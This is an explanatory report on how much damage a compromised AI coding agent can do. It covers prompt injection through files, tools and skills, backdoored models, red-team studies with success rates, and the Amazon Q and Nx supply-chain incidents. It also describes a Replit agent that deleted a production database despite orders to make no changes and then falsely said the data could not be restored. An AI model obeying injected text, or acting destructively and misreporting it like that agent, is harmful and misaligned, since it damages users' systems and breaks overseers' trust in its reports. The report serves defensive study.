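# The Range of Harm from a Compromised AI Coding Agent

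## What a coding agent can reach and how it is compromised

An AI coding agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read files, run commands and change code, with or without a person approving each step. Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub Copilot are widely used examples. A compromised agent is one whose actions serve an attacker, because of something it read, the way it was configured, or a change to its software or its model. The range of harm, which security writers call the blast radius, is everything the attacker can then read, change or destroy. It depends largely on what the agent could do before it was compromised.

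Many developers now use such agents every day. JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026), based on a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers, reports that 90% used one at work at least weekly in May–July 2026, and 68% daily. JetBrains sells coding tools, and Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports a lower figure, with 40% of developers saying in April that they used agents daily. Stack Overflow asked about agents for any kind of work, which should have raised its figure, so the gap probably reflects who answered and what they counted as an agent. Among all of Stack Overflow's respondents, daily use rose from 14% in 2025 to 37%.

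### An ordinary session

Suppose a developer asks an agent to find out why a web shop rejects customers whose names contain an accent. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes how such a job usually goes. The agent runs the project's tests, reads the error output, finds and opens the relevant source files, edits the code and runs the tests again. The model uses each result to choose the next step, and a long job can take dozens of steps. In this example, the agent also looks up a text-handling library's documentation on the web. Once the tests pass, it pushes the change to the repository, the shared store of the project's code and history, often hosted on a service such as GitHub. The change becomes a pull request, a proposal that a colleague can review and merge.

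That session used access to the local machine, the internet and the code repository. On the local machine, the agent can read files, write files and run commands. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026), a paper on restricting agents' permissions, treats running commands as the broadest of these, because an unrestricted command can also reach the network, read secrets, rewrite the project's history or install software. The three kinds of access therefore overlap, and an agent with no web tool can still get online if its commands have network access.

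Any page the agent fetches from the internet, such as a documentation page, may contain text that an attacker wrote. The agent can also send files out over the same connection. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* lists both dangers and adds that the agent may bring malware or vulnerable code into the project. An agent can look things up without an open connection. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex by default answers web searches from an index that OpenAI maintains, and the commands it runs have no network access.

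Repository access lets the agent read private code and submit changes that other people will run. Once merged, a bad edit spreads from one laptop's copy of the project to every colleague who updates theirs, and in time to the shop's customers. Agents' permissions vary widely. GitHub allows its Copilot cloud agent to push to only one branch, a separate line of work within the repository, and requires a person to review and merge the result. An agent that pushes with a developer's login has all of that developer's rights, which in a small project may include changing the main version directly.

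### Permissions inherited from the user

An agent started from a developer's terminal normally runs under that developer's account, with the same operating system permissions. Anthropic tells Claude Code users that the agent can do anything they can do from the command line. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) criticizes this arrangement for reversing a principle that the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out in 1975. They said a program should have only the privileges its job requires, and no access unless someone grants it.

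Inherited permissions matter most because of credentials. A credential is a password, key or token that gives access to a system. A developer's machine tends to accumulate them, such as a key for pushing to the repository and perhaps tokens for publishing packages and for the cloud account where the company's databases run. Fixing the accent bug requires at most the repository key. But if the developer's programs can read all three, so can the agent, which can then use them to reach systems outside the laptop. An attacker who copies one can keep using it from another computer after the developer closes the agent, until the credential expires or somebody revokes it.

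Some products give the agent less access. On a developer's machine, Codex's default settings let commands write only inside the active workspace, and in the cloud version OpenAI removes configured secrets before the agent starts work. Users can loosen some of these settings, and the trend is towards more access. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that the company's developers now routinely give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which the company would have refused outright a year earlier.

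Claude Code originally relied on the developer to check risky steps. It could read files freely but had to ask before writing, running a command or using the network. Many users have stopped checking closely, or at all. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 25% of interactive sessions began with permission prompts bypassed, and that users approved 97% of the prompts that did appear. About 62% of users had at some point bypassed the prompts or told the program to stop asking about commands. On August 14, 2026, Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default on several paid plans. In this mode, an automated classifier reviews most actions and blocks those it rates as risky, so the share of sessions in which a person approves each step has presumably fallen since. These are the maker's figures for one product, though JetBrains found it to be the most widely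 used, with 39% of professional developers using it at work.

### On a laptop and in a build pipeline

Some agents run unattended in a build pipeline, often called CI/CD, which is the automated system that tests, packages and publishes code. Pipelines hold many credentials because, as NSA and CISA's *Defending Continuous Integration/Continuous Delivery (CI/CD) Environments* (2023) explains, their tools have to prove their identity to one another and to the systems on which they install the software. On GitHub's pipeline service, each job runs on a machine called a runner, usually a temporary one. Depending on its configuration, a runner may receive the repository's contents, a token for the repository, cloud credentials, keys for outside services and tokens for publishing packages, according to Microsoft's *Securing CI/CD in agentic world* (2026). A publishing token gives access to the release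 channel, which is the package registry or extension marketplace through which software reaches its users.

Teams now use agents in these pipelines to review pull requests, fix failing tests and sort issues (the bug reports and requests that people post on a project's page). *GitInject* (2026), a study of attacks on such agents, describes them as inheriting the privileges of the workflow, the automated job they run in. They hold a repository token, can run commands on the runner and, in some configurations, can trigger other workflows.

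A user starts the laptop agent and is at least nominally present while it works, whereas an event starts the pipeline agent. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) points out that in many projects a stranger can cause that event simply by opening an issue. The laptop often holds a wider range of things worth stealing, including personal files and unrelated projects, and an attacker can return to it the next day. A temporary runner disappears when its job ends, along with anything planted on it, but a stolen token or a malicious release can outlast it. A pipeline agent may therefore have access to less than a laptop agent and still have a much more direct route to the software's users.

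### Four kinds of harm

Arbitrary command execution is the ability to run any command on a machine with the permissions of the hijacked program. An attacker who makes the agent erase the developer's documents has used this ability, even if no data leaves the laptop and no other system is involved.

Exfiltration means moving data to a place where the attacker can read it. The agent exfiltrates the web shop's customer list if it uploads the list to the attacker's server, but not if it only opens it.

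A backdoor is a hidden change to code, settings or a model that gives an attacker later access or control. For example, code added to the shop's login system could accept a password only the attacker knows. The change may cause no harm until the attacker uses it.

Lateral movement means using access to one system to enter another, as when an attacker takes a cloud key from the laptop and uses it to log in to the shop's database.

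One attack can involve all four harms, and command execution is often the means to the others. The distinctions still matter because a measure against one harm may not prevent another. Cutting off the network stops the upload of the customer list but not the erasure of the documents, and a backdoor can still leave the machine later, when the developer makes a normal push.

### Routes to compromise

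An agent can also wreck a system without an attacker, for instance by misreading its task. Anthropic classes this as model misbehavior, separate from attacks by outsiders. Attackers can compromise an agent in several ways.

The most discussed way to compromise a coding agent is prompt injection, in which an attacker places text where the model will read it so that the model treats it as instructions. This works because the developer's request and the contents of the files reach the model in a single stream of text, and the model has no reliable way to tell instructions from data. In a chatbot, the result is a bad answer, which the user can reject. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell*, stress that a coding agent can turn the same text into commands on the developer's machine.

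Almost anything the agent reads can carry such text, including comments in source code, test output and messages from a connected chat service. Who is exposed depends on who writes the text and whose agent reads it. Visitors' agents read a project's README, the introductory document written by its maintainers, while the maintainers' own agents read issues, which anyone with an account can write. A developer can also unknowingly give the agent such text. In an internal exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher emailed an employee a ready-made prompt that looked like ordinary work, and the employee ran it.

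Injection attempts in public repositories appear to be rare. Nakibly and Babo searched about 142.7 million GitHub issues, pull requests and comments for text hidden from human readers but addressed to AI agents. They confirmed 2,281 cases, most of them notes from projects to their own agents. Only 43 were attacks, roughly one in 3.3 million items. But these attacks were well aimed. Of the 43, 24 addressed a specific agent that the project itself ran, 19 tried to steal secrets, and 19 targeted repositories belonging to Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or the software company Elastic. The search did not cover injections in visible text, and it counted attempts whether or not an agent obeyed them. A low rate per item is also not very reassuring for a project whose agent reads every issue, since a single attack might be enough to compromise it.

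An attacker can also compromise an agent through a project's configuration files, sometimes without involving the model at all. Some of these files contain standing instructions that the agent loads at the start of each session, so a prompt injection added to one is loaded every time. Others contain settings that the agent's software acts on directly, without going through the model. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws in Claude Code that let code run before the user had consented to anything. In the most direct case, Claude Code read a downloaded project's settings at startup and ran a command they specified before asking whether the developer trusted the folder. Anthropic has since changed Claude Code to process those settings only after the developer confirms that they trust the folder. Liu and colleagues describe a flaw in GitHub Copilot that combined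 prompt injection with a change to settings. Text hidden in source code could lead the assistant to change the editor's settings so that commands no longer needed approval.

Attackers can also tamper with the software around the model. Developers add extensions to their editors, packages to their projects and "skills" to their agents. A skill is a file of instructions for a particular kind of task, sometimes with programs attached. Liu and colleagues cite a scan by the security company Snyk of 3,984 skills from public registries, which found critical security issues in 13.4%. Not all of these issues were deliberate, but 91% of the skills Snyk confirmed as malicious combined prompt injection with conventional malware. Publishing a skill required little more than a text file and a week-old GitHub account. Inspecting a tool before installing it helps less when the tool runs on someone else's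 server, because the operator can change it after the developer has approved it.

An attacker who has already put malware on the machine by some other means can then use the coding agent installed there. If the malware runs under the developer's account, the agent may add little to its permissions, but it makes the attack more flexible. A conventional malicious program follows a fixed script and may fail in an environment its author did not foresee, whereas an agent can follow a general instruction and adjust its search to what it finds.

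The last route is through the model itself. An attacker who altered a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) or slipped material into its training data might make it write flawed code whenever a certain phrase appeared and behave normally otherwise. Checking the project's files or the agent's software would reveal nothing, because neither would have been tampered with. Developers who use a hosted model depend on its provider to prevent this. Those who download a model and run it themselves also have to trust the source of their copy.

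## Controlled tests: how much damage researchers could cause

In a typical test of a coding agent, researchers put an attacker's text or tool where the agent will come across it, give the agent an ordinary task and record what happens. Two studies published in September 2025 were among the first to test for several kinds of damage in several products.

### The September 2025 studies

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (*Your AI, My Shell*, 2025) wrote 314 test attacks covering 70 techniques from ATT&CK, a public catalogue of methods that real intruders have used. They hid each attack in a rules file, which developers often download to tell an agent how to write code for a particular language or framework, and asked the agent to tidy up the project according to those rules. They tested Cursor 1.2.2 and GitHub Copilot in the VS Code editor (version 1.102), both set to run commands without asking. They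 ran each of the 2,826 tests once.

A test counted as a success if the agent ran the malicious command, even if the command did not achieve its purpose. Software judged the tests, and two of the researchers checked 339 results by hand. They found that the software was 99.1% accurate and that 89.6% of the successful attacks had done everything the attacker wanted.

Cursor, left to choose its own model, carried out between 66.9% and 84.1% of the attacks, depending on the project. Copilot, which Liu and colleagues tested on only one project, carried out a smaller share, 52.2% with Claude Sonnet 4 and 41.1% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The table below shows Cursor's rates by type of harm, averaged over five projects. Some attacks count in more than one row.

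| Type of harm | Test attacks | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access (getting into a system) | 3 | 93.3% |
| Discovery (mapping the machine and its files) | 56 | 91.1% |
| Impact (destroying data or disrupting a system) | 20 | 83.0% |
| Command and control (linking the machine to an attacker's server) | 17 | 80.0% |
| Collection (gathering data to steal) | 20 | 77.0% |
| Execution (running an attacker's code) | 30 | 75.3% |
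| Privilege escalation (gaining higher permissions) | 38 | 71.5% |
| Credential access | 39 | 68.2% |
| Defense evasion (hiding from security tools) | 113 | 67.6% |
| Persistence (keeping access for later) | 37 | 62.7% |
| Exfiltration | 9 | 55.6% |

Exfiltration has the lowest success rate, but that rate is based on nine attacks, and between two and seven of them succeeded depending on the project. This is weak evidence that agents are less likely to send data out than to collect it.

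In a smaller experiment with 20 attacks, the developer's wording made little difference, and between 15 and 19 attacks succeeded whatever the developer asked for. The attacker's wording mattered far more, and two of the five versions reduced the number of successes to zero and one. Taking away the agent's ability to run commands might not have helped much. In a further 314 tests, the agent was told to put the malicious code into the project, and it did so in 277, where the code would have run the next time the developer started the program.

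These percentages measure reachable harm, meaning damage an attacker can cause under conditions the researchers chose, rather than observed harm, meaning damage that has happened to somebody. The 84% rate does not show what share of Cursor's users have lost data, because Liu and colleagues supplied the malicious file themselves, switched approvals off and ran everything on isolated virtual machines. It is also not an upper limit, because they wrote the attacks in plain language and made no serious attempt to disguise them. A determined attacker might have succeeded more often.

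In *Takedown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) looked for flaws in eight widely used agents' own software and asked whether an attacker could combine them. They withheld the agents' names and versions because some vendors were still dealing with their reports. They found 15 security issues. Some were lax policies, such as letting an agent read or write files outside the project without asking. Others were programming errors, such as mistakes in how an agent checked a command before running it.

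Lee and colleagues chained these issues together to run arbitrary commands in five agents and steal data in four, including files from outside the project. They counted an attack only if it worked from start to finish without any user action or approval beyond the original request. In several cases, this required getting past an approval step. They report neither the number of trials nor a success rate, so the study shows that these attacks were possible but not how reliably they worked.

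Vendors fixed two of the issues and assigned them numbers in CVE, the public register of software flaws. They already knew about some of the others. They dismissed some further reports as intended behavior, and Lee and colleagues left those out of their 15. The vendors' rules often exclude attacks that begin with something the user does, such as asking the agent to read a web page. Lee and colleagues object that reading web pages and copying repositories are everyday tasks, which seems fair, since a developer can hardly use a coding agent without doing either.

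Besides the flaws in Claude Code and Copilot described earlier, Liu and colleagues' 2026 article lists CVE entries for similar flaws in Codex, Cursor, Windsurf and Zed.

### Newer releases and newer models

Both studies tested software that is now more than a year old. *Red-Teaming Coding Agents from a Tool-Invocation Perspective* (Xie, Luo and colleagues, 2025) also began with 2025 products, but a later revision adds newer releases and models from 2026. The revised paper is the most useful comparison of old and new software because it applies the same attack to both.

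The attack assumes that the developer has connected the agent to an outside tool that an attacker controls. The developer then asks for something harmless, here a maze game, and the attacker uses text from the tool to try to make the agent run a command. Xie and colleagues counted a trial as a success if the agent called its command tool with that command. They made up to ten attempts for each pairing of agent and model.

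Among the older releases, the attack worked on all 25 pairings, with success rates from 20% to 100%. The pairings covered Claude Code, Cline, Copilot, Cursor, Trae and Windsurf. In one case, a small model that checked commands for Claude Code correctly flagged the attacker's command as an injection, but the main model ran it anyway.

The results for newer releases varied much more. Xie and colleagues ran the same older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, in both releases of four of the agents, so the results for those four can be compared closely.

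| Agent (older and newer release) | Sonnet 4.5, older release | Sonnet 4.5, newer release | Sonnet 4.6, newer release | Gemini 3.1 Pro, newer release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (2.0.37, 2.1.138) | 70% | 0% | 0% | not tested |
| Cursor (1.7.39, 3.3.30) | 100% | 20% | 0% | 30% |
| Cline (3.20.8, 3.82.0) | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Windsurf (1.12.27, 2.2.17) | 90% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

Updating the agent while keeping the same model almost eliminated the attack in Claude Code and Cursor but had no effect on it in Cline or Windsurf. Xie and colleagues attribute the difference to a design change in Claude Code and Cursor, whose newer versions initially show the model only the names of connected tools. The model therefore does not see the attacker's tool description, which starts the attack.

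They call this change the decisive defense and say that agents without it remain exposed whichever model they use. Their own results contradict the second claim, because the attack failed in Cline and Windsurf, which had no such redesign, when either agent used Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Opus 4.7. Either a redesigned agent or a resistant model could block most of these attempts, but a developer who had neither was about as exposed as before. In Trae, the rate also depended on the model, at 100% with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0% with GPT-5.5. Copilot is missing from the newer results because GitHub had suspended new individual subscriptions.

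A zero in the table does not prove immunity, because an attack with a one-in-ten chance of working would still fail ten times in a row about 35% of the time. The result for Claude Code is firmer, since the attack failed with all four models tried in the newer release. The test also stops at the call to the command tool. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that whether damage follows depends on the machine's own restrictions.

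The same products were also vulnerable to other attacks. *Beyond the Payload* (2026) examines repositories that an attacker has altered. When the attacker's text was in a test file and researchers asked the agent to run the project's tests, the attack succeeded in 45.0% of runs on Codex with GPT-5.5, which had done well against the malicious tool. The rate was 12.5% on Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6. With the older GPT-5.4, it was 51.3% on Codex but only 11.8% on OpenCode, an open-source agent, so the software around the model made a large difference here too.

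In that experiment, the agents warned the user in only 2.5% to 10.3% of runs. When the text was in a configuration file and the job was to set up the project, they gave warnings in 20.0% to 38.9% of runs. Attacks also succeeded less often in that setting for three of the four combinations, at rates of 31.0% or less. The protection a developer gets from one agent could therefore differ considerably between two routine jobs.

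Two studies from October 2026 separate their results by type of harm. *Trojan Horse* (2026) tests poisoned repositories in Codex and Claude Code. In one comparison of three GPT-5.6 models, exfiltration attempts succeeded in 50% to 100% of cases, with 14 to 26 cases per group. In most of the groups the study reports, attempts to plant a backdoor failed more often than they succeeded.

*CARI* (2026), a study of attacks delivered while an agent is running, reports even higher rates. The attacks stole SSH credentials, which developers use to log in to other machines, in 294 of 300 trials. They stole API keys, which programs use to log in to online services, in 94.0% of trials. Both figures cover only the theft, not any later movement to other systems. Results varied more for attacks that tried to add the attacker's own login key, which would have given the attacker lasting access.

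The trials in *CARI* also show why a modest success rate can be enough for an attacker who can try repeatedly. Each attack succeeded at least once in 15 attempts against every combination of model and programming language. An attack that works 12.5% of the time has about a 74% chance of working at least once in ten independent attempts. Real attempts are not fully independent, because an agent that refuses a piece of text once will often refuse it again, although an attacker can change the text between attempts.

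### False data in place of false instructions

In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) disguised the attacker's text as trustworthy data, such as the name of a comment's author, instead of as an instruction. A deceived agent continues with the user's job but relies on false information.

Choi and colleagues demonstrated two harms on the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. In the first, a developer asked the agent to apply a fix recommended by a project's maintainer. The agent mistook a stranger's comment for the maintainer's and ran the stranger's command on the developer's machine. In the second, the agent merged a malicious pull request after reviewing a harmless change that the attacker had invented. Both attacks had to get past an approval step.

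The attacks on the three coding agents were proofs of concept, and the paper reports no success rate for them. Its percentages come from other experiments. In one, six models were given structured data without running inside an agent, and the attacker's false entries fooled them in 31.3% to 43.3% of the attack cases that used a common data format. In another, GPT-5.2 worked in a simulated office with email, chat, banking and travel bookings. With no added defense, 49.1% of 108 false-data attacks succeeded, compared with 0.2% of 935 ordinary prompt injections.

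In the second comparison, GPT-5.2 had become very resistant to the familiar attack, but a variation on it still worked about half the time. Other low attack success rates in this field, including those for newer models in the table above, may likewise reflect resistance to one attack more than security in general. In the simulated office, only one defense stopped all the false-data attacks, and with that defense the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 86.5% to 36.5%.

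OpenAI, Google and Anthropic acknowledged the reports from Choi and colleagues. The paper does not record any fixes.

### Models with a backdoor trained into them

An attacker can also distribute a model that is already compromised. Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Kerkoporta* with two versions of Qwen3.5, a family of models whose weights anyone can download and modify. The two versions have about 4 billion and 9 billion parameters, so they can run on widely available hardware. The researchers trained each to take a harmful action whenever a certain phrase appeared in something the agent read, then ran the altered models in Claude Code, Codex and the open-source agent Pi.

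The researchers tested three actions: deleting the project's working folder, leaking every command the developer later ran, and giving the attacker remote control of the machine. They counted a trial as a success only if the action had its intended effect in the test environment, a stricter standard than in most of the other studies. Success rates in Claude Code ranged from 84.1% to 94.8% across the two models and three actions, on five public repositories that had not been part of the training. After further training to restore ordinary coding ability, the highest rate rose to 96.2%.

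The backdoor worked less reliably outside Claude Code, the agent the researchers had used to build their training examples. In one set of altered models, it succeeded in 97.0% of Claude Code trials for the smaller model and 91.0% for the larger, compared with 74.0% and 77.0% in Pi and 37.3% and 63.0% in Codex. An attacker can also make the backdoor selective. Syros and colleagues built versions that activated in Claude Code only when a particular tool was available, and these never activated in Pi, even when the trigger phrase appeared. A company could therefore screen such a model in one agent, approve it, and deploy it in another where the backdoor would activate.

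Ordinary tests of ability might not reveal the tampering. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems from GitHub, the smaller model's score fell only from 42.9% to 40.9% after the tampering. On a set of command-line tasks, its score rose from 31.0% to 35.6%. The larger model recovered less well, finishing at 47.3% on SWE-bench Verified, down from 54.3%, mostly because it ran out of time on more problems. A careful buyer might notice that drop but would have little reason to suspect a backdoor.

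The attack required many poisoned training examples. With a tenth as many poisoned examples as normal ones, or fewer, the backdoor never worked on unfamiliar repositories. With a quarter as many, it worked in 32.7% to 63.4% of trials, and the highest rates required half as many. The models also mentioned the trigger in their written reasoning, which a person or a monitoring program could have caught, although other researchers have trained models to hide such signs.

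These results apply to models downloaded from an untrustworthy source, and they do not suggest that the models behind commercial coding agents contain backdoors. Syros and colleagues ran the tests in sandboxes and did not release the altered models. They also describe work by Hu and colleagues (2026), who planted a backdoor earlier, in the text a model first learns from. The backdoor survived later training meant to make the model useful and safe, and caused an agent to produce a malicious command. An attacker using this method would need to control only some of that text, not the finished model.

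### Attacks collected from real projects

How often harm occurs depends on how many attackers try, how often an agent reads what they write, how often it obeys, and what it can access when it does. Controlled tests mainly measure how often agents obey, usually with attacks that researchers have refined to make them do so. Xie and colleagues, for example, extracted each agent's hidden instructions and then adapted their attacks to that agent.

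Nakibly and Babo tested five current models against the 43 attacks they had found in public GitHub projects. The models had mock tools, so they could not cause damage, and each gave one response to each attack. All 43 attacks failed against four of the models, including Anthropic's Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5. About one in five succeeded against the fifth, a small and fast model.

This rate is much lower than in most of the laboratory studies, probably because the models were newer and the attackers had not tuned their text against them. The fifth model's result still matters because, as Nakibly and Babo point out, small, fast models are the natural choice for an agent that has to read every new issue, and most of the successful attacks targeted such agents. Projects may also be running older models than the ones in the replay. In one successful attack, the model contacted the attacker's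 address and printed the environment variables, where build pipelines often keep their credentials.

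## Amazon Q, July 2025: a release that told the agent to delete data

In July 2025, Amazon released a version of its coding assistant, Amazon Q Developer, that contained an attacker's instruction to delete the user's local files and then whatever the agent could reach in the user's cloud accounts. The instruction was in version 1.84.0 of the assistant's extension for the VS Code editor. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, says that no customer lost data, The Information reported.

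### How the change got into a release

The extension's code is public on GitHub, where anyone can propose a change by submitting a pull request. AWS builds and tests the code with CodeBuild, its build pipeline service. AWS (2025) disclosed that if CodeBuild automatically ran the code in an outsider's pull request, that code could extract the token the pipeline used to log in to GitHub. An attacker had taken the token this way for two AWS projects, the Q extension's repository and a set of libraries for Microsoft's .NET platform.

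The theft would have mattered much less if the token had only allowed reading, since the code was already public. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) identifies the underlying weakness as an "inappropriately scoped" token, one with more permissions than its job required. The attacker could use it to add code directly to the repository, and AWS's release process then included that code automatically. No AI agent took part in the break-in. AWS had given an ordinary pipeline too much privilege, a mistake Saltzer and Schroeder warned against in 1975.

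Zenity Labs' *Reconstructing a timeline for Amazon Q prompt infection* pieces together the dates from public GitHub records. The attacker added the malicious code on Sunday, July 13, and AWS released version 1.84.0 on July 17. Late on July 18 (UTC), the project's developers removed the change that pulled the instruction into releases. They published a clean version, 1.85.0, about four and a half hours later, so 1.84.0 was the newest version for roughly 31 hours. Toulas (2025), in *Amazon AI coding agent hacked to inject data wiping commands*, dates the clean version to July 24, but the GitHub records are probably better evidence because they carry exact times.

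The attacker tried to avoid notice. They kept the instruction out of the main version of the code and altered a packaging script to add it only when AWS built a real release, so the project's ordinary tests would not have encountered it. For the altered script, they copied a description that another account had used for a different change. Michael Bargury, a co-founder of the security company Zenity, told The Stack that this was the work of a sophisticated attacker, despite the crude instruction and the attacker's public rants about Amazon.

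The attacker gave a simpler account in 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent*, the first press report, claiming to have just submitted a pull request to the project before planting the code. The attacker also claimed to have received administrator credentials after a request in late June, but Zenity Labs found no activity in the repository that month from the account that later planted the instruction. Both versions could be partly true, since a pull request from another account might have exposed the token. Bargury complained to The Stack that outsiders had still not seen the request that exposed it. He also asked AWS how long its repositories had been vulnerable and what else the token could have changed.

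AWS has since made this kind of theft harder, but it still strongly advises customers against automatically building pull requests from people they do not trust, because code in a build can use anything the build environment can. AWS's *Unanchored ACCOUNT_ID webhook filters for CodeBuild* (2026) describes a different CodeBuild configuration mistake, found by outside researchers, that could have given an outsider administrative permissions over four other AWS repositories.

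### What the instruction asked for

The attacker's instruction, written in ordinary English, told the agent to return the computer almost to its factory state and to delete files and cloud resources. Corey Quinn, who writes the newsletter Last Week in AWS, went through the text on the day the story broke. The agent was to erase the user's local directories, including the home directory, but leave hidden files. It was then to look for AWS accounts configured on the computer and use Amazon's command-line program to delete servers, stored files and user accounts. The instruction also told it to log the deletions on the same machine.

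Quinn's description doesn't mention copying data to the attacker or leaving a way back in. The instruction is therefore an example of the simplest use of arbitrary command execution, in which the commands themselves do the harm. MITRE, the organization behind the ATT&CK catalogue, has a separate technique for this, *Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation*, which it defines as an attacker's use of an agent's tools to destroy data and so interrupt access to systems or services. Any tool that can change data may be enough.

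An attacker needs to do less to destroy data than to steal it, because stolen data has to reach the attacker. A company that discovers a stolen key can revoke it, which may prevent further use, but it can recover a deleted database only if a copy exists somewhere the attacker's commands could not reach.

### What the agent's access would have allowed

The attacker's code tried to start the Q Developer CLI, a version of the assistant that runs in a terminal, rather than use the chat window inside the editor. Zenity Labs found that the code tried to do this with approval prompts turned off. If it had worked, the agent could have deleted anything the developer's account could delete, without the developer's approval.

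Even if the code had worked, it would not have wiped every machine. Developers who had installed the extension but not the CLI would presumably have been safe, and the model might have refused to delete the data. However, Cursor often carried out destructive attacks in Liu and colleagues' 2025 tests, which suggests that refusal would have been a weak protection, although those tests involved a different product and different models.

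The local damage would have been limited to one computer. The developer of the web shop described earlier might lose documents and several days of unfinished work. Code already pushed to the repository would survive there, and colleagues would have their own copies.

The cloud part could have been far worse because of the credentials on the laptop. When a command comes with a valid key, the cloud service checks what the key permits, but it has no direct way to tell whether the developer or a hijacked agent issued the command. A deletion that starts on a laptop can therefore remove the database that the shop's customers are using. MITRE's *Data Destruction* lists stored files, machine images and databases among the things attackers delete once they have access to a cloud account.

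The size of this loss would have depended on what each user's cloud key permitted. With a read-only key, the agent could not have deleted anything in the cloud account, and the developer might have lost only a local folder. A key for a test account would have exposed the test systems. With full administrative rights over the production account, the agent could have deleted the company's servers and customer data, and perhaps any backups kept in the same account, taking the company offline.

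A later flaw in the same extension also gave attackers a way to reach the cloud from a developer's laptop. SecurityWeek's *Amazon Q Flaw Enabled Cloud Credential Theft via Malicious Repositories* reports that researchers at the security company Wiz found a way to steal developers' cloud credentials by luring them into opening a malicious project. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026), commands in the project's configuration files could run automatically once the developer agreed to trust the folder. AWS has patched the flaw. In the Nx incident of August 2025, attackers went further and used stolen tokens to take control of a company's cloud account.

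Bargury pointed out that the person who tampered with Q could also have used the same access to put a backdoor on every developer machine that used the affected AWS tools. The backdoor would not have needed an AI agent, because an editor extension is itself a program running on the developer's machine. Matt Moore, the chief technology officer of the software security company Chainguard, told The Stack, "AI wasn't the problem. It was the bait." He blamed the leaked credential and the lack of further defenses behind it.

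Moore is right about the break-in, and an ordinary malicious program could have erased the home directory just as well. The agent's flexibility would have helped the attacker mainly in the cloud, where each user's accounts are set up differently. That flexibility made a broad attack easier to write, but most of the range of harm came from the attacker's control of the release channel and from the credentials on users' machines.

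### What happened on users' machines

The extension had nearly one million installs at the time, according to Toulas. That figure covers the extension as a whole, and AWS's bulletins do not give the number of people who received version 1.84.0.

AWS inspected the malicious code and concluded that it had reached users but failed because of a syntax error. The company had said earlier, in a statement quoted by AWSInsider (2025), that the change was improperly formatted and would not have worked. But Toulas mentions reports that the code did execute, though without causing harm, and The Stack wrote that the faulty prompt could be seen executing on customers' machines.

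NIST's *CVE-2025-8217 Detail* (2025), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, reports that the injected code ran whenever the extension started, but a syntax error prevented it from successfully calling the Q Developer CLI. The attacker's code was therefore active on users' computers, but the agent that was supposed to delete data never began the task. Amazon rated the severity as medium, at 5.1 out of 10, which seems to reflect the broken code more than the access the attacker had.

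Quinn objected that AWS could not know whether any customer had suffered damage. The record of deletions would have stayed on the user's computer, where AWS could not look. This was a fair criticism of the company's first statement, in which AWS said only that it had "confirmed" that no customer resources were affected. The later explanation is stronger because it rests on a defect in the code that should have caused the same failure on every machine, though it is still AWS's finding about its own product. Deletions in the cloud would probably have left traces in AWS's systems too, but the bulletins do not mention a search for them.

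The error may have been deliberate. SC Media reports that the hacker claimed to have made the code defective on purpose, as a warning and to see whether Amazon would admit to poor security. The Stack also thought the error was probably intentional. Users kept their files either because the attacker chose to spare them or because the attacker made a mistake. Neither AWS's review process nor an approval prompt stopped the deletion.

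AWS did not publish its first advisory until the evening of July 23, after the press report and five days after the project's developers removed the change. An Amazon spokesperson told Toulas that customers could install the new version "as an added precaution," but the company's bulletin says users should stop using every copy of 1.84.0, including modified ones. Even a prompt warning might have come too late if the code had worked, because it ran when the extension started. A user could have lost files within minutes of updating, well before the developers withdrew the release.

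In the same month, another coding agent did delete live data, with no attacker involved. Jason Lemkin, founder of the business software community SaaStr, was building an app with an agent from Replit, a platform that writes and hosts software. By SaaStr's account, the agent deleted the app's production database, which held 1,206 executive records and about 1,200 company profiles, although Lemkin had repeatedly told it to make no changes. The agent still had permission to change the database, and Replit then used a single database for both development and live data. The agent also wrongly reported that nobody could restore the records, but Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered them himself. A malicious instruction could have destroyed the same database, because the agent would have had the same permissions. Replit responded by separating the development and live databases and restricting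 the agent to the development one by default.

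## Nx, August 2025: from stolen tokens to control of a cloud account

In August 2025, a month after the Amazon Q release, an attacker published malicious versions of Nx, a free tool that JavaScript developers use to build and test large projects. Unlike the code in the Amazon Q release, this code worked, and it stole login tokens from well over a thousand developers. An intruder used one of the tokens to take over a company's cloud account, copy its files and delete its production servers. The malware also started any coding agents it found on a machine and asked them to list files worth stealing. Security researchers call the attack s1ngularity, after the attacker's name for the repositories that held the stolen data.

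### How an outsider could publish Nx

Nx is installed about 6 million times a week from npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. *S1ngularity* (Strumpflohner, 2025), Nx's own account of the attack, explains how the attacker obtained the token for publishing Nx to npm. The attacker first exploited a bug in a pipeline job that checked the titles of pull requests. The bug let part of a title run as code, and outsiders can write titles. The job held no secrets, but it ran with a token that could change the repository. The attacker used that token to start Nx's publishing pipeline with an altered script, which sent the npm token to the attacker.

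The Nx team had already learned of the mistake and removed the job from the main version of the code. *s1ngularity* (Kurmi, 2025) adds that the team had not fully understood how the job could expose secrets held elsewhere, and that the attacker probably used an older branch that still contained it. The token had write access because Nx's repository kept an old default setting. GitHub made read-only access the default in February 2023, but only for new repositories. As at Amazon, an ordinary pipeline had more privilege than it needed.

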